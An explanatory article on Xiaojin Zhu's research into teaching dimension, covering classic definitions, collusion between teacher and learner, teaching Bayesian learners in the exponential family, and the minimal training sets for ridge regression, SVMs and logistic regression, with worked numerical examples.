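# Xiaojin Zhu's work on teaching dimension for Bayesian and linear learners

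## What teaching dimension counts

Teaching dimension (TD) is the smallest number of training examples a teacher needs to make a given learning algorithm (the learner) arrive at a model the teacher has chosen (the target model). The teacher is whoever designs the training data. The teacher knows the target model, and knows the learner well enough to work out what any training set would produce, but can convey the target model only through examples.

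Xiaojin (Jerry) Zhu, a computer scientist who holds a Vilas professorship at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, extended this idea from abstract learners to ones that people use. His 2013 NeurIPS paper, *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, covered learners that update probabilities. A 2016 ICML paper by Zhu, Ji Liu and H. Gorune Ohannessian worked out the count for ridge regression, support vector machines and logistic regression, three standard ways of fitting a linear model. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2016) expanded that paper for a journal and added a discussion of what counts as cheating between teacher and learner. On the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Machine Teaching* page, Zhu describes the field as "the control of machine learning". This description also explains the interest from computer security, since someone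 who poisons training data is acting as a teacher with bad intentions.

### A threshold on a line

Zhu's opening example in 2013 is a simple learning problem. Each item is a number between 0 and 1, and it is white if it falls below a threshold θ and black otherwise. The learner sees some items with their colours and has to estimate θ.

If the items arrive at random, the learner can only place θ between the highest white item and the lowest black one. With n items, those two are about 1/(n+1) apart on average, so the error shrinks roughly as 1/n. A learner that picks its own items and asks for their colours (active learning) can run a binary search. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so the error shrinks as 1/2ⁿ. A teacher who already knows θ can show one white item just below it and one black item just above it, as close together as needed, so two examples are enough to reach any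 error above zero.

For an error of one in a thousand, that means about a thousand random examples, ten questions, or two examples from a teacher. For one in a million, it means about a million random examples, twenty questions, or still just two examples from a teacher. As Zhu puts it, the active learner has to explore, while the teacher can guide. The positions of the teacher's two examples must give θ to as many digits as the accuracy requires, and a count of examples doesn't include those digits.

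### The classic definition

Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, and Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, independently defined teaching dimension about two decades before Zhu's work on it. The journal versions of these reports appeared in 1991 and 1995.

Teaching dimension is defined for a set H of hypotheses, each of which assigns a label to every possible item. A hypothesis is consistent with a training set if it agrees with every label in it. A training set is a teaching set for a target h* in H if h* is the only member of H consistent with it. The teaching dimension of h* is the size of its smallest teaching set, or infinity if it has none. The teaching dimension of H is the largest teaching dimension among its members.

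Both pairs of researchers wanted training sets that would work for any learner that always picks a hypothesis consistent with its data. Liu and Zhu express the same requirement using a single learner, the version-space learner, which keeps every hypothesis consistent with the data and prefers none of them. Teaching this learner succeeds when the training set leaves exactly one hypothesis.

Their worked example uses the integers from 1 to 10 as items and eleven thresholds, 1 to 11. An item is labelled −1 if it is below the threshold and +1 otherwise. To teach the threshold 9, the teacher labels 8 as −1, which leaves only 9, 10 and 11, and then labels 9 as +1, which removes 10 and 11. One example would not be enough, because a −1 label removes thresholds only from the bottom of the range and a +1 label only from the top. One example is enough for the thresholds at either end, since labelling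 10 as −1 leaves only the threshold 11 and labelling 1 as +1 leaves only the threshold 1. So TD is 1 for the first and last thresholds and 2 for the nine in between.

In a case like this, one can find the smallest teaching set by eye. In general, finding it is a covering problem, in which each example rules out some of the hypotheses other than the target and the goal is to rule them all out with the fewest examples. Shinohara and Miyano proved this problem NP-complete, so a fast method that always finds the minimum is unlikely to exist. They also gave a greedy procedure that comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

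### One target, several learners

Now let items and thresholds be any real numbers. The version-space learner runs into trouble. However close together the teacher puts its −1 and its +1, infinitely many thresholds fit between them, and no finite training set leaves just one. The teaching dimension of every threshold is infinite. (This does not contradict the two-example result above, which asked for any accuracy and not for θ exactly.)

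Liu and Zhu call this counterintuitive, because a support vector machine (SVM) learns the exact threshold from two examples. Of all the thresholds consistent with the examples, an SVM selects only the one with the widest margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest example on either side. With two examples, this is their midpoint, so a teacher who places a −1 at θ* − ε and a +1 at θ* + ε teaches θ* exactly.

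They state this for any ε > 0, and it is true for a learner that simply maximizes the margin. Most SVMs in use instead minimize a sum of two terms: a penalty for each example that the model fits badly, and a penalty on the size of the model's parameters, usually λ/2 times their squared length. This difference matters for everything Liu and Zhu go on to prove. The second term, the regularizer, keeps the model from fitting noise in the data, and the regularization weight λ sets how strongly it pulls the parameters toward zero. For this kind of SVM, the two examples must each lie at least √(λ/2) from the target, which is 0.1 when λ is 0.02. If they are closer, the regularizer keeps the model's slope too small for either example to reach its margin. Moving the threshold slightly then raises the penalty on one example by as much as it lowers the penalty on the other, so a range of thresholds is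 equally good for the learner.

Liu and Zhu remark that a regularizer acts as a Bayesian prior. A prior is the probability a Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any examples. When an example arrives, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of seeing that example if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. With a uniform prior, each of the eleven integer thresholds starts with probability 1/11. After the first teaching example, thresholds 9, 10 and 11 each have probability 1/3, and after the second, threshold 9 has probability 1.

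In 2013, Zhu showed that classic teaching dimension is a special case of a broader problem, in which the teacher weighs the learner's remaining error against the effort of teaching. With noise-free labels, the learner's prior hardly matters, because an eliminated hypothesis stays eliminated. The prior begins to matter when examples only make a hypothesis less likely, because the teacher then has to overcome whatever the learner favoured at the start.

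All this led Liu and Zhu to write the teaching dimension with two arguments. For a target h* and a learning algorithm A, which turns a training set D into a set of hypotheses A(D),

TD(h*, A) = the smallest |D| such that A(D) = {h*}.

The classic teaching dimension is TD(h*, A) where A is the version-space learner. Liu and Zhu think the older notation, which includes only the hypotheses, may have led people to believe that teaching dimension depends on the hypotheses alone.

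The number of examples needed to teach a concept depends on the concept, as a class used since the start of the teaching literature shows. The class has n items, x₁ to xₙ. For each item there is an indicator concept hᵢ, which is positive on xᵢ and negative everywhere else, and there is also a concept h₀, which is negative on every item. A version-space learner can learn any hᵢ from one example, its positive item. Teaching h₀ requires all n items, because each negative example eliminates only one other concept. Goldman and Kearns proved that removing h₀ leaves a class in which every concept has a teaching dimension of 1.

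In 2008 F. J. Balbach proposed a learner that makes use of the teacher's helpfulness. A helpful teacher of hᵢ would show one positive example and stop, so a learner that sees two negative examples can conclude that the target is h₀. This reduces the count for h₀ from n to 2. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, took the reasoning further: a helpful teacher of any hᵢ would not show a negative example at all, so one negative example is enough to identify h₀. With a thousand items, teaching h₀ therefore takes 1,000, 2 or 1 examples, depending only on the learner.

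The requirement of 1,000 examples also shows how strict the classic definition is. Shinohara and Miyano built a class of the same shape out of binary strings of length at most n, where one concept needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 teaching examples (2,046 for n = 10), but the class is easy to learn from random data. A learner given random examples needs only an approximately correct answer, and a hypothesis that is wrong about one rare string is approximately correct. A teacher in the classic setting must still eliminate that hypothesis. Teaching dimension therefore differs from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of items that a class can label in every possible way and governs how many random examples a learner needs. Goldman and Kearns proved that each can exceed the other. The indicator class, for example, has a VC dimension of 1 and a teaching dimension of n.

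### Collusion

If a learner may take the teacher's helpfulness into account, it is hard to say how much it should be allowed to infer. Zhu points out in the 2013 paper that the threshold on the line might need only one example, an item placed exactly at θ*, if the learner knows that the item marks the threshold. At the extreme, teacher and learner agree on a code beforehand, and the item is a number that encodes θ* to machine precision. Zilles and colleagues give a discrete version in which teacher and learner order the items and the concepts, and the jth item stands for the jth concept, whatever the concepts are. Researchers call this collusion, or a coding trick. Zhu's 2013 framework excludes it by assuming that the learner treats designed examples like any others.

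Goldman and Kearns ruled out collusion between teacher and learner by requiring a teaching set to work for every consistent learner, which meant that h₀ needed n examples. In *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, Goldman and Mathias (1993) proposed a less strict rule. As Zilles and colleagues state it, teacher and learner may cooperate as long as the teacher's examples are consistent with the target and the learner still returns the target when anyone adds more correctly labelled examples. Under the second condition, the teacher cannot convey information by leaving an example out.

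The rule excludes crude codes. Liu and Zhu describe a learner that ignores the content of its examples and only counts them, so that five examples mean h₅. One more correct example changes h₅ to h₆, which violates the second condition. But the rule permits some schemes that look like the tricks above. For example, a learner that always puts the threshold at the lowest black item it has seen satisfies both conditions. One black item at θ* teaches it exactly, and no further correct example can move the threshold, because every other black item lies higher.

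Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, found a more awkward case. The items 0, 1, 2 and 3 are arranged in a circle, and each of four concepts contains a different pair of neighbours. The classic teaching dimension is 2, but Goldman and Mathias's rule allows 1, because the teacher can show just the first item of the pair. The rule equally allows showing just the second, so a learner told only that 1 belongs to the target cannot tell {1, 2} from {0, 1} unless it knows which convention the teacher follows. Fallat and colleagues argue that agreeing on the convention in advance could count as collusion, and they propose a stricter rule.

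For Liu and Zhu, the problem is instead that the rule excludes ordinary algorithms. Ridge regression fails both conditions. The teacher has to cancel the regularizer, so the example that teaches a target has a label that the target itself would not assign. Adding correct examples will also generally change what ridge regression learns.

They propose dropping the idea of a colluding pair. The learner publishes its algorithm A, and the teacher's fixed strategy is to find the smallest training set D for which A(D) is the target. There is then no secret agreement to rule out, but one has to ask which learning algorithms are admissible.

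This definition is tidier and suits learners that solve an optimization problem, but it shifts the problem of coding tricks more than it solves it. Liu and Zhu's learner that counts its examples is a well-defined function from training sets to hypotheses, and so is their learner that looks at where a single item lies and ignores its label. Both have a teaching dimension under the new definition. Liu and Zhu say that neither seems a reasonable learner, and they acknowledge that their view does not settle what a coding trick is. They also cannot rule these learners out for contradicting the training data, since ridge regression can do that too. Six years later, Fallat and colleagues reported that there was still no general definition of collusion.

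If the learner can be designed freely, a low teaching dimension may reflect only a good code for conveying the target through the examples. For an existing algorithm such as ridge regression or an SVM, it measures the fewest examples the algorithm needs to learn the target, even though the general question of what teaching dimension measures remains open.

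## Teaching a Bayesian learner

Noisy examples never eliminate a hypothesis completely, so if teaching a Bayesian learner means leaving only one, the teaching dimension of every target is infinite. Zhu therefore looked for the best compromise between accuracy and cost. The teacher chooses the training set D that minimizes

loss(D, θ*) + effort(D).

The loss measures how far the learner is from the target model θ* after seeing D. The effort measures how hard D is for the teacher to provide, usually as a fixed amount c per example.

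Zhu's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it reduces to −log p(θ*|D), where p(θ*|D) is the posterior probability (or density) that the learner gives the target. The sum −log p(θ*|D) + effort(D) is the teaching impedance (TI) of the training set, and lower is better. This sum resembles what a regularized learner minimizes, but the teacher knows θ* and searches over training sets.

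### Price and accuracy

For the earlier example of eleven integer thresholds, with a uniform prior and 9 as the target, the loss without any teaching examples is log 11, about 2.40. The first of the two teaching examples leaves three thresholds and a loss of log 3, about 1.10, and the second brings the loss to zero. If each example adds 0.05 to the TI, the teacher should give both. If each adds 1.2, giving one example has a TI of 2.30, slightly lower than the 2.40 for two examples or none, so the teacher should give one and leave the learner undecided between three thresholds. Above about 1.30 per example, the teacher should give none.

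Zhu recovers the classic teaching dimension by making the effort per example small. If C is the set of concepts, the prior is uniform and the labels are noise-free, an effort of at most 1/|C| per example is small enough. Suppose a training set leaves k concepts, where k is more than one. The teacher can eliminate the k − 1 wrong ones with at most k − 1 further examples, which add at most (k − 1)/|C| to the effort. This lowers the loss by log k, which is more than the added effort. The best training set is therefore the smallest one that leaves only the target. Zhu also gives a looser condition, an effort below 1/TD per example. This is correct for logarithms to base 2 but can fail for natural ones. If one example separates two concepts and the effort per example is 0.9, teaching has a TI of 0.9, while not teaching has a TI of 0.69.

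Simon and Telle (2023), in *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching*, study learners that return the single most probable concept in a finite class. They proved that, with labelled examples, the most favourable prior can lower the teaching dimension of the class by at most one compared with a uniform prior. This result assumes that the learner's likelihoods also suit the class as well as possible in both cases.

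With base-2 logarithms, the loss is the number of bits the learner still lacks. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) uses this to explain the teacher's advantage for a learner that locates a target point from comparisons between pairs of options. A learner that picks its own question cannot know the answer in advance, so it gains at most one bit on average. If a question splits the learner's belief into a quarter and three quarters, the answer gives 2 bits one time in four and about 0.4 bits otherwise, for an average of 0.8. A teacher who knows that the target lies in the smaller part can give the learner 2 bits every time. In this setting, a teacher who knows the target can always remove at least half of the learner's belief with one example.

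When θ is continuous, p(θ*|D) is a density and can be arbitrarily large. Two examples a distance ε apart, on either side of a threshold, have a TI of log ε + 2c, which falls without bound as ε shrinks. Zhu contrasts this case with one where the learner, perhaps a child or a robot, has trouble telling similar items apart. If the effort is c/ε, the TI becomes log ε + c/ε, which is lowest when ε = c.

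In another of Zhu's examples, the learner has to decide between two Gaussian distributions with variance 1/2, one centred on −1/4 and the other on 1/4. The target is the left one. Very negative examples would settle the matter at once, so Zhu allows only values between −d and d. The teacher then repeats −d about (1/d) log(d/c − 1) times. For d = 1 and c = 0.1 this is 2.2, which rounds to two examples, and the learner ends up 88% sure of the target. A third example would cost more than the extra certainty is worth. If c is d/2 or more, the formula gives no examples. (Zhu's paper mentions only the stricter condition c ≥ d; Zhu's conference poster has d/2.)

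### Choosing totals, then examples

In general, the teacher has to choose both the number of examples and the value of each, which is a hard search. Zhu splits it into two easier steps for learners whose models belong to the exponential family. This family includes the Gaussian, Poisson and multinomial distributions, and its members have the form

p(x|θ) = h(x) exp(θᵀT(x) − A(θ)).

T(x) is a short list of numbers computed from an example, and A(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Zhu also assumes a conjugate prior, meaning that the posterior has the same form as the prior. Two parameters, λ₁ and λ₂, describe the prior. After n examples they become λ₁ + s and λ₂ + n, where s is the sum of T(x) over the examples. The prior therefore works like λ₂ earlier examples whose T(x) values sum to λ₁. The sufficient statistics are s and n, and nothing else about the training set affects the learner.

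The first step is to find the n and s that minimize

−θ*ᵀ(λ₁ + s) + A(θ*)(λ₂ + n) + A₀(λ₁ + s, λ₂ + n) + effort(n, s),

where A₀ is the normalizing term of the prior. If n may be a fraction and s any vector, this is a convex problem (as long as the effort is convex too), and standard software can find its minimum. The teacher then rounds n to a whole number, or to zero if it is negative. Zhu notes that trying several whole numbers around n gives better results.

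In the second step, which Zhu calls unpacking, the teacher looks for n examples whose values of T(x) sum to s. If T(x) is just x, n copies of s/n work. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance are both unknown, T(x) is the pair (x, x²), and the choice is less obvious. Three examples with totals (3, 5) could be 0, 1 and 2, or 1/2 and (5 ± √13)/4. Zhu's general method starts with random draws from the target distribution and adjusts them numerically to bring their totals closer to s, but it may stop at a local optimum.

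### The mean of a Gaussian

Suppose the learner knows the variance σ² of a Gaussian and has to learn its mean. Its prior for the mean is itself a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and the target is μ*. Zhu's first step gives

s = (σ²/σ₀²)(μ* − μ₀) + nμ* and n = 1/(2c) − σ²/σ₀².

If both variances are 1, the prior mean is 0, the target is 1 and each example carries a penalty of 0.05, then n is 9 and s is 10. The teacher can give nine examples at 10/9, or about 1.11, which overshoots the target on the side away from the learner's prior. The prior counts as one more example at 0, so the posterior mean is 10/10, which equals the target. Nine examples at 1 would give a posterior mean of 0.9 and raise the TI by 0.05, the same amount as the penalty for one example.

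Nine identical examples are also very unlikely to come from a Gaussian with variance 1. Zhu calls such a set "alarming", but this learner takes the variance as given, so it cannot detect the anomaly.

Getting the mean right does not require nine examples. Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017), in *No Learner Left Behind*, show that one example is always enough, if the teacher places it at

μ* + (σ²/σ₀²)(μ* − μ₀).

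In the case above, this is a single example at 2. The other eight only make the learner more certain, reducing the posterior variance from 1/2 to 1/10. Zhu's 2013 loss is lower when the learner is more certain, and the TI falls from 0.62 for one example to 0.22 for nine. Zhu, Liu and Lopes measure only the squared error of the posterior mean, so their teaching dimension is 0 if the prior is already close enough and 1 otherwise, however far off it is.

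The formula for n is negative when σ₀² is below 2cσ². Zhu concludes that the teacher should then not teach at all, because the learner is too stubborn for the small change to be worth the effort. This is correct if the prior is already centred on the target. If it isn't, the rule can go badly wrong. The formula for n assumes that s takes its best value, and at n = 0 this value is (σ²/σ₀²)(μ* − μ₀), but an empty training set always has a total of zero. Comparing the two options directly shows that one well-placed example beats none whenever

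c < ½ log(1 + σ₀²/σ²) + (μ* − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²).

The last term grows as the learner gets more stubborn. With a prior variance of 0.01 and the other numbers unchanged, following the rule means not teaching, which gives a TI of 48.6. A single example at 101 gives a TI of −1.3. Even if no example may exceed 2, a hundred examples at 2 put the posterior mean on target with a TI of 3.3. Not teaching therefore makes sense if a stubborn learner is roughly right, but one that is wrong is well worth teaching under this loss. Trying several values of n, as Zhu advises, would catch the mistake, provided that the teacher scores n = 0 with a total of zero.

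### Three outcomes, three dimensions

A single extreme example can cancel a Gaussian prior because the examples can take any value. Counts are less flexible. Zhu's multinomial case has three outcomes, with target probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The learner's prior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (6, 3, 1), as if it had already counted six of the first outcome, three of the second and one of the third. Each example adds 0.3 to the teaching effort.

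| Examples of each outcome | Effort | Loss | TI | Learner's average estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6.60 | 6.60 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 3 | 1.51 | 4.51 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 |
| 0, 2, 8 | 3 | −0.35 | 2.65 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 |
| 317, 965, 1933 | 964.5 | −8.25 | 956.25 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |

The algorithm chose (0, 2, 8) over (1, 3, 6), the set that matches the target exactly. The chosen set leaves out the outcome the learner already expects too often. Zhu also drew 100,000 random sets of ten from the target distribution. Their average TI was 4.97, and the best of them only equalled 2.65. The algorithm returned the 3,215 examples in the last row when there was no penalty for using more examples. The counts would have kept growing if the software had not reached its limit on function evaluations.

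The best set still leaves the learner far from the target. The learner gives the first outcome a probability of 0.30, three times the correct value, because the teacher can't remove the six counts that the prior assigns to that outcome. Bringing the average estimate exactly to the target requires a total count of 60, which takes at least 50 examples (0, 15 and 35) and makes the effort term alone 15. A training set can have a low TI and still leave the learner inaccurate, because TI weighs the learner's error against the teacher's effort.

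In Zhu's last example, the teacher conveys both the mean and the covariance of a three-dimensional Gaussian. The target mean is the origin, and the learner's prior mean is (1, 1, 1). With an effort of 1 per example, the algorithm chose four points that form a tetrahedron centred on (−1/4, −1/4, −1/4), which overshoots the target mean by exactly enough to cancel the prior mean. The TI of this set was 1.69. Random sets of four points had an average TI of 9.06, and the best of 100,000 such sets had a TI of 1.99.

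### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS published four anonymous reviews of the paper together with Zhu's reply. Three reviewers complained that Zhu had ignored very similar work in cognitive science. *The Rational Basis of Representativeness* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) had defined a good sample of a category as one that strongly raises the odds of that category over the alternatives. For a Gaussian and an uninformative prior, the best sample has the same mean and variance as the target. *Optimal Language Learning* (Rafferty and Griffiths, 2010) had looked for the data that maximize p(θ*|D), which is the same as minimizing Zhu's loss when the number of examples is fixed. With a uniform prior, it found that the best counts are proportional to the target probabilities.

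Zhu accepted the criticism, called the omission "our negligence" and cited both papers in the published version. He also described what was new: a penalty for using examples, which can make it best to teach little or not at all, and one algorithm for all conjugate models. This account seems fair. For ten examples and Zhu's target, Rafferty and Griffiths's rule gives (1, 3, 6), the set that scored 4.51. Their objective would also produce an overshoot with a lopsided prior, so the overshoot was implicit in the earlier work. They used a uniform prior, which left no bias to correct.

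One reviewer doubted that unpacking works and asked what guarantees that a whole number of examples can reproduce the optimal totals. Zhu's reply did not address this. The published paper suggests adding constraints to the first step, such as requiring the sum of squares to be at least s₁²/n for a Gaussian, where s₁ is the sum of the examples. Rounding can still violate these constraints. For example, if the first step returned n = 2.4 with a sum of 3 and a sum of squares of 4, the constraint would hold. But n then rounds to 2, and two numbers that add up to 3 have squares that add up to at least 4.5. The multinomial results avoid this problem because unpacking there only means rounding the counts. For any other set, the teacher can compute the TI of the final examples, but there is no bound on how much worse they may be than the optimum.

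Two reviewers pointed out that a teacher usually doesn't know a student's prior. In a footnote already in the June 2013 draft, Zhu calls this knowledge a strong assumption and suggests that a teacher could estimate the learner's state by "probing" it with tests. In the reply to the reviewers, Zhu left the matter to future work.

Zhu and colleagues gave a partial answer four years later, when they asked how many examples a teacher needs for a whole class of learners with different prior means. If the means range from μ_L to μ_U and every learner must end up within a distance δ of the target, the number is

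((μ_U − μ_L)/(2δ) − 1) σ²/σ₀²,

rounded up, and at least one unless all the learners are close enough already. A single learner whose prior mean is uncertain poses the same problem. With both variances equal to 1, a prior mean anywhere between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the answer is nine examples. For a target of 1 they can be the same nine examples at 10/9 as before. Extra examples therefore also insure the teacher against a wrong guess about the prior. If tests could first locate the prior mean to within an interval of length 0.4, one example would be enough. The result still assumes that the teacher knows the range of the means and that all the learners have the same known prior variance.

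The same two reviewers objected that people are not passive Bayesian learners. Good teachers watch how a student responds and adapt, whereas the order of the examples makes no difference to Zhu's learner. Zhu toned down the claims as he had promised. The June draft justified the focus on Bayesian learners partly by "some evidence" that humans learn this way, while the published version mentions only that such models are widely used in machine learning and cognitive science.

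The evidence in Tenenbaum and Griffiths would not have settled the point. When 278 students rated how well sequences of coin flips represented different coins, the Bayesian model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.94, but a similarity-based model reached 0.92. The students were also judging examples rather than learning from them.

More recent work doesn't assume that the learner reasons perfectly. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) studies learners that sometimes make mistakes when they check whether an example fits a hypothesis. Suppose the target is "numbers ending in 7" and the teacher wants to rule out the primes. The teacher could show 27 as a number that belongs, but a learner might mistake it for a prime. If that happens 10% of the time, showing 13 as a number that doesn't belong is better, because learners rarely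 fail to recognize 13 as prime.

Telle and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-5-nano, a small language model, with its reasoning set to the minimum, because stronger models made almost no mistakes on the task. The model had to work out which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides a given number. When it was taught with a single example, chosen from the numbers on which its divisibility checks were reliable, the model answered wrongly less than 10% of the time, and often never. A teacher who ignored these errors could pick examples on which the model was wrong more than half the time, and in some cases always. The link between reliable checks and correct answers was weaker when teaching took two examples. Telle and colleagues put people in the same category of learner but did not test any. Their teacher also has to question the learner many times. They asked the model 100,000 questions to measure its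 error rates for five concepts and a thousand numbers.

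## Teaching a linear learner

A single extreme example can cancel a Gaussian prior, however strong the prior is. Whether this also works for ridge regression, an SVM or logistic regression depends on how much a single example can influence the model.

All three are linear learners. The model is a vector θ of weights, one for each feature, and the learner's prediction for an item x depends only on the weighted sum x·θ. Given the examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the learner picks the θ that minimizes

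ℓ(x₁·θ, y₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ·θ, yₙ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where ℓ is the loss on one example and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Ridge regression predicts a number, and its loss is ½(x·θ − y)². The other two learners predict a class, +1 or −1, and their losses depend on the margin m = y(x·θ), which is positive if the predicted class is right. The SVM's loss is 1 − m until the margin reaches 1, and zero from there on. Logistic regression's loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

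The teacher may use any real vectors as items and may repeat them. For ridge regression, any number can serve as a label.

### How hard one example can pull

Each example pulls θ along the direction of its item, and the regularizer pulls θ back toward zero. At the learner's solution these pulls cancel. For the target θ* to be the solution, the training set must therefore satisfy the optimality condition

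λθ* = s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ,

where sᵢ is the rate at which the loss on example i falls as xᵢ·θ grows. Liu and Zhu use this condition in both halves of their method. They first prove that no training set below a certain size can satisfy it and leave θ* as the only solution. Then they build a training set that succeeds. If its size equals the lower bound, that number is the teaching dimension.

They prove three lower bounds. The simplest counts degrees of freedom. If the regularizer doesn't depend on some direction in parameter space, only examples can fix the model along that direction, and each example can fix at most one such direction. The teacher needs one more example to balance the regularizer's pull on the rest of the model, unless the target already minimizes the regularizer there. When the regularizer applies to every weight, this gives a minimum of one example. Many linear models also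 have a bias term b, a constant added to the weighted sum. The regularizer usually doesn't apply to b, which raises the minimum to two.

Another bound comes from the strength of the regularization. For the SVM, taking the dot product of both sides of the optimality condition with θ* gives λ‖θ*‖² on the left and the sum of sᵢ(xᵢ·θ*) over the examples on the right. An example with a margin below 1 contributes its margin to this sum, because the SVM's loss falls at a rate of 1 there. An example with a margin above 1 contributes nothing, because its loss is zero. At a margin of exactly 1, the loss has a kink, so the contribution can be anything from 0 to 1. No example contributes more than 1, so the teacher needs at least λ‖θ*‖² examples.

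This number of items, rounded up to a whole number n, is also enough. The teacher gives n copies of the item λθ*/n with the label +1. Each copy has a margin of at most 1, and their pulls add up to exactly λθ*.

By the same argument, an SVM of this kind cannot learn a weight vector longer than √(n/λ) from n examples, however the examples are chosen.

For logistic regression, an example with margin m contributes m/(1 + eᵐ). This is at most about 0.2785, when m is about 1.28, so the teacher needs at least λ‖θ*‖²/0.2785 examples. In ridge regression, the contribution is (x·θ*)(y − x·θ*). The teacher can make this as large as necessary by raising the label y, so the regularizer's strength doesn't set a minimum number of examples.

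The last bound extends this argument to SVMs and logistic regression with a bias term b. The argument doesn't apply directly because the regularizer doesn't include b, so Liu and Zhu shift every item along the target's weight vector w* until the target's bias becomes zero. The shifted examples still satisfy the optimality condition, and the argument then works with w* in place of θ*.

| Learner | Exact parameters, no bias term | Exact parameters, with bias term | Decision boundary, no bias term | Decision boundary, with bias term |
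|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| SVM | ⌈λ‖θ*‖²⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/2⌉ | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | ⌈λ‖θ*‖²/0.2785⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/(2 × 0.2785)⌉ | 1 | 2 |

In the table, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The counts apply when at least one target weight is nonzero. For the SVM and logistic regression with a bias term, the proofs do not rule out that exact parameters can be taught with one fewer example than the table lists.

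The decision boundary is the line or plane where a classifier switches from one class to the other. Multiplying all the parameters by the same positive number doesn't move it, so a teacher who only cares about the boundary can aim for a version of the target with very small parameters, which the regularizer barely penalizes.

### The target (3, 4)

Suppose the target is θ* = (3, 4), there is no bias term and λ = 1, so λ‖θ*‖² is 25.

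Ridge regression needs one example, such as the item (3, 4) with the label 26. The target predicts 25 for this item, and the overshoot of 1 cancels the effect of the regularizer, much like the overshoot for Bayesian learners. If the learner also has a bias term with a target value of 0, the overshoot would also raise the bias. A second example, the item (0, 0) with the label −1, prevents this.

To learn the weights (3, 4), the SVM needs 25 copies of (0.12, 0.16), labelled +1, and logistic regression needs 90 copies of roughly (0.144, 0.192). A longer vector would not reduce the number of items the SVM needs. Given (3, 4) once, the SVM learns only the weights (0.12, 0.16), because they already bring its margin to 1 and larger weights would increase the regularization penalty without reducing the loss.

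One copy of (0.6, 0.8) is enough to teach the SVM the boundary alone. The SVM then learns the weights (0.6, 0.8), which classify every item exactly as (3, 4) does, so the other 24 examples are needed only to teach the length of the vector. The length matters more in logistic regression because it determines how confident the predicted probabilities are.

None of the formulas contains the number of features, whereas the VC dimension of linear classifiers with a bias term is one more than the number of features. In *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, Liu and Li (2026) proved that for finite classes, the smallest teaching dimension allowed by Goldman and Mathias's collusion rule is at most the VC dimension. Ridge regression breaks that rule, so this limit doesn't apply to the table.

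The independence from the number of features is less impressive than it sounds, because each example contains one number per feature and so a single example can hold the whole target vector. The length of the target vector also tends to grow with the number of features. If every weight is 1 and λ is 1, teaching an SVM with 10,000 features takes 10,000 examples.

### If the teacher has λ wrong

The overshoot has to match the regularizer. If the ridge learner's λ is really 10, the example above teaches it roughly (2.23, 2.97), which is only 26/35, or 74%, of the target.

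How much this matters depends on which teaching set the teacher picks. For ridge regression, Liu and Zhu give a family of one-example teaching sets, in which the item is aθ* and the label is a‖θ*‖² + λ/a for any nonzero a. With a = 10, the item is (30, 40) and the label is 250.1. A learner whose λ is 10 still learns 99.6% of the target, because the item's squared length, 2500, is much larger than λ. The fragility is therefore mostly a problem for teachers who must keep their items small.

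The SVM behaves differently. If λ is really 10, the 25 copies teach it only 10% of the target. But if λ is smaller than the teacher assumed, it still learns the target exactly, because the pull of the examples stops at a margin of 1. A teacher can use this as insurance: 250 copies of (0.12, 0.16) teach (3, 4) exactly for every λ up to 10. Another way to cope with an error would be to watch the learner and correct it as it goes. *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching* (2023) calls this iterative teaching, as opposed to batch teaching, in which the teacher hands over the whole set at once.<br>

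The number of examples needed depends not only on λ but also on whether the SVM sums or averages the losses over its examples. If it averages them, each example contributes at most 1/n to the balance, so all n together contribute at most 1. One example is then enough if λ‖θ*‖² is at most 1, and no number of examples can teach the target if it is larger. With λ = 1, the target (3, 4) takes 25 examples when the losses are summed and cannot be taught when they are averaged, although one example is still enough to teach its boundary.

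### Experiments, and a gap of one

In one of the numerical checks in the ICML version of the paper, Liu and Zhu taught a target with every weight equal to 1 to an SVM with 10,000 features and no bias term. They set λ to 0.00005, which makes λ‖θ*‖² equal to 0.5, so in theory one example is enough. They trained the SVM on a single item with 0.00005 in every position, and each learned weight was 1.0001.

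They also taught an SVM the weights (2, −1) and the bias 2, with λ = 1. The construction behind the table gives three copies of (1, 3) labelled +1 and three copies of (0.2, 3.4) labelled −1. A numerical solver found two other six-item sets that teach the same parameters, one when set to prefer items close to the origin. The solver also found a two-item set that teaches only the decision boundary: (−0.17, 0.08) labelled +1 and (−1.43, 0.72) labelled −1. From these two items, the SVM learned the target parameters scaled down to 63%, the largest scale at which two items are enough in theory.

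In this task the lower bound is five, and the construction uses six items. Liu and Zhu suspected that such gaps were "a technicality and not intrinsic" and left the exact value open. In their ICML experiments, they looked for an answer using two tasks with a lower bound of three and an upper bound of four, both with target weights (−0.5, 0.8) and bias 2. With λ = 2.247192 the solver found a three-item set, and with λ = 3 it found a four-item set but none with three. They concluded that the teaching dimension can take either value.

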